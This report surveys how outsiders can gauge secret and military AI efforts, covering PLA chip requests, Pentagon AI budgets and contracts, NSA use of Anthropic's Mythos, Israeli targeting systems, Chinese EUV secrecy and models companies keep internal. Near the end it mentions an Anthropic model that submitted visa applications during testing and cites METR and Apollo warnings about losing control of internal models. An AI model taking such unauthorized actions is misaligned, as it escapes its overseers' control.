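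In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s for research with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller one from Alibaba. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about 25 years to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But the DeepSeek model takes up about 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so it fits in the memory of two H100s. The laboratory was evidently planning to use existing models rather than train a frontier model.

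McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models. Army units' requests for DeepSeek support this, since they would have less reason to ask for it if the army had something better. But the army might have a secret model that it keeps from ordinary units.

Military buyers in Costello's records sought specific chip models 540 times, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's restricted A100 and A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* reports Nvidia's reply that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than the records show. That is a good reason to doubt that the PLA has a secret frontier project, but it could still run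 commercial models on a few servers. Sellers often hid American chips inside servers described as Chinese, so a search for brand names will miss some purchases.

Outsiders now find it harder to check this research. In 2021 CSET put its raw contract data online, but the requests in the 2026 study are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. McFaul and Bresnick cite requests up to 2026, which shows that the PLA has continued to publish some notices, but researchers have to save these before they disappear.

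### What American budgets and contracts reveal

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publishes its spending plans in advance. It requested $46.0 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure for the 2027 fiscal year, according to its *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview*. The plan includes regional computing centres at home and abroad, portable units for use in the field, and a "strategic training core".

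Epoch AI's average cost for a complete data centre is about $55,000 per H100e, so $46 billion would buy roughly 840,000 H100e. That is more than half the capacity of Colossus 2, and at 40% of peak speed it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about nine days. The real figure could be quite different, because newer chips cost less for the same speed, secure buildings cost more, and some of the money would go to other equipment. Even so, the department was asking for enough money to train a frontier model itself.

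The published figures are hard to reconcile. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centres and supercomputers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports a $4.2 billion line that had received no money in the two previous years. The trade publication MeriTalk calls the $46 billion a multi-year effort, so the smaller sums may be parts of it. The request also depended on Congress passing a separate spending bill, so it shows what the Pentagon wanted rather than what it has.

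The same budget includes a request for $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence". Publicly, the money is meant to speed up "disruptive capabilities", but the details are classified. Foreign analysts can learn that the programme exists and roughly what it costs, which is more than they can learn about any classified Chinese programme from the PLA's notices.

Contracts identify the companies involved. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On 1 May 2026 it announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, would put their AI on its classified networks (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). For unclassified work, staff use the GenAI.mil platform, which had 1.7 million users by July (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform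 on 31 August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

Outsiders can learn little from these announcements about how soldiers and analysts use the models. The agreements for classified networks allow any "lawful operational use", and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that the intended uses were unclear. The Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop which of the eight companies already had permission to operate on those networks. But the contracts suggest that the American military, like the Chinese one, has so far relied mainly on commercial models.

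Much of the rest became public through a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's Claude was the first model from the GenAI.mil partners to reach classified networks. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Reporters covering the dispute then found out who was still using the company's models.

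The press has reported on the NSA's use of Anthropic's models, which the Pentagon's budget and contract announcements did not disclose. In April, two sources told Axios that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview (The Decoder, *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*). Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations but named only 12, and the NSA was among those it did not name (Kanchwala, 2026, *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*). The Financial Times later reported that the agency was using Mythos for offensive hacking, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*). By 24 June, parts of the agency had lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos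 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

### Russia, Iran, Israel and the Gulf states

The broadest public source for other countries is the *Global Military AI Tracker*, which leaves out the United States and China. In June 2026 it covered 73 countries and listed military AI activity in all of them. It defines that activity very broadly, counting drone work and AI developers that are merely well placed to supply an army. The tracker shows that interest in military AI is nearly universal, but it is little help in finding the few countries that might build an advanced model.

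Israel's classified systems are unusually well documented because insiders have talked to journalists. Inkstick's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics* notes that the army has reportedly used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to suggest targets in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

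In March 2025 the same two outlets and The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was developing a language model trained on intercepted Palestinian conversations. The dataset reportedly held about 100 billion words. Suppose the model had 70 billion parameters and each word took three tokens. One pass through the data would need:

6 × 7 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

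That is about 1% of the EU's threshold, or less than three months of computing on 25 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. An intelligence agency could therefore build a powerful surveillance tool using hardware that fits in one room and would not be visible in satellite images.

Some of the evidence about Russia comes from the battlefield. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a captured Russian attack drone, the V2U, that used a small Nvidia computer to find targets. The Insider, an investigative website, has obtained documents on weapons cooperation between Russia and China, including a protocol signed after talks in Moscow in June 2023. One of the five subjects was autonomous drones that attack in swarms. Captured drones and weapons plans are good evidence of what Russia wants on the battlefield, but analysts can learn almost nothing from them about whether it has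 a secret frontier model.

Iran's own programme is harder to judge, because much of the evidence is official boasts. In July 2023 Iranian commanders said that a new naval cruise missile used AI to plan its route, a claim outsiders could not confirm. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it tracked. This shows that Iran's hackers wanted a capable model and had found one abroad. It doesn't rule out a domestic project, though export controls would make a large one difficult to equip.

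The United Arab Emirates publicises its civilian AI but is much less open about its military spending. A government-funded institute in Abu Dhabi publishes the Falcon family of open-weight models, and the country is building very large data centres with American partners. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the standard source for military spending figures, gave no estimate of the Emirates' total in its 2025 data, according to the tracker. Without that total, analysts can hardly estimate the share that goes to AI. Saudi Arabia has also publicised its state-owned AI company, Humain, but outsiders know of its plans mostly from deal announcements.

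### A secret chipmaking machine in Shenzhen

A Chinese project to build chipmaking equipment shows how long a state can keep a large technical programme out of the news. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Manufacturers need these machines to make the most advanced chips efficiently. Only ASML sells them, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

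The team finished the prototype in early 2025, most of a year before the public heard of it. The wider government effort had lasted about six years. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology, apparently unaware that a prototype already existed. He may still be right about a commercial machine. The prototype produced the right kind of light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters' *China starts production home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported that the machine was still years from production in 2026.

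To keep the project secret, former ASML engineers worked under false names, and one recruit recognised old colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei, which coordinates the work, kept its teams apart so that they did not know what the others were doing. Thousands of engineers at many companies and institutes took part, but few could have described the whole project.

Some parts of the project were already visible. Since 2019, China had publicly offered signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 to chip experts working abroad. A team led by ASML's former head of light-source technology had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and a research institute had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography specialists. These clues showed that China was working on EUV lithography, but not that it had a machine. Reuters learned that from two people with knowledge of the project.

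The case is evidence that a programme with thousands of staff can avoid leaking quickly, but it is weaker evidence that a frontier AI project could be hidden. The prototype fills one factory floor, where satellites cannot see it, while a frontier training run needs a lot of power and cooling, which are harder to hide. It is also not known whether foreign intelligence agencies had found the machine earlier. The case would be more comparable to an AI project that spread its chips over ordinary data centres and separated its teams in the same way.

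### Speculation about a complex near Beijing

A huge building site can attract theories based on little evidence. In January 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of a 1,500-acre military site southwest of Beijing, where construction seems to have begun in mid-2024. American officials believed the deep holes there would hold wartime bunkers for China's leaders, according to Taiwan News. A former US intelligence official expected the site to replace an old command centre in the nearby Western Hills (Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon*).

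Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested another use in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, written for his newsletter, the China-Russia Report. The piece probably dates from August 2025 or later, since it mentions a podcast interview that appears to be War on the Rocks' *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race with China?*, released on 14 August 2025. Webster argued that a military site would explain heavy security, that underground halls would hide the computers, and that a nearby lake could cool them and partly mask their heat. He also said that he had found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and that his search was preliminary and not a specialist's.

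The argument is weak even as speculation. Webster compares the site with a 92-acre Meta campus in Louisiana, but 92 acres is the floor area of the planned buildings. The land covers 2,250 acres, more than the Beijing site. A lake would not make the heat disappear either. A lake holding 5 million cubic metres of water and receiving 1 gigawatt of heat would warm by about 4°C a day if none of the heat escaped. In practice the surface would lose heat to the air, but only by becoming clearly warmer than nearby lakes, which a thermal satellite could detect.

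Webster rightly adds that a government with a covert programme would try to conceal the evidence, but the same argument could be made about any large building in China. An analyst would want to see a large new substation, power lines, or deliveries of servers and cooling equipment before taking the theory seriously. The theory rests on a plausible motive and a large site, without the several insiders who supported the Shenzhen report.

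Some state-backed work on general AI in China is not secret. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes such projects in Wuhan and the computing centres they use. Analysts who focus on secret facilities could overlook programmes that local governments openly promote.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

The United States publishes budgets, permits and company accounts, but outsiders often don't know what its best AI models can do. Developers use new models internally before announcing them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and they never release some models. Two cases from 2026 show different ways outsiders can learn about such models.

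Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but restricted access to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The public could use a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, from 9 June, about two months later. Until then, outsiders had to rely on reports from Anthropic and the selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded from the public evidence that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Analysts could therefore roughly assess a restricted model after its announcement, though its developer could do so earlier.

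OpenAI revealed an unreleased model by publishing the model's work. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mathematicians could check the results without access to the model, and about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer could verify, as the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

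The manuscripts are strong evidence of the model's mathematical ability. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them, mostly from a single prompt. But the proofs do not reveal the model's size, its training compute, or its skill at hacking or biology. They show that the model existed by 6 October, but OpenAI could have been using it for weeks or months by then.

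In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, argued that testing a model just before release is too late, because thieves can steal it as soon as it exists and staff can misuse it or lose control of it inside the company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the British group Apollo Research warned that a company could use its models to speed up its own AI research and pull far ahead of its rivals without anyone outside noticing. Both groups wanted companies to test models earlier and to tell outsiders, or at least governments, more about internal use.

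The most useful facts would be fairly simple: when a company began using a model internally, how much computing capacity it gives the model, and whether the model does AI research. Today outsiders have to infer them from leaks, research results and accidents. For instance, an Anthropic model drew official attention while still in testing because it submitted visa applications, but a model that behaves well and stays on the company's servers gives outsiders no such evidence.

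Chinese companies keep models private too. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that this leaves outsiders with "limited visibility into their true capabilities", and that the real gap between the United States and China could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. An analyst in Beijing has the same problem with American companies, and can read the Pentagon's budget, count the cooling units at Colossus 2 and test every model on sale in America, and still not know which models engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic are using internally.
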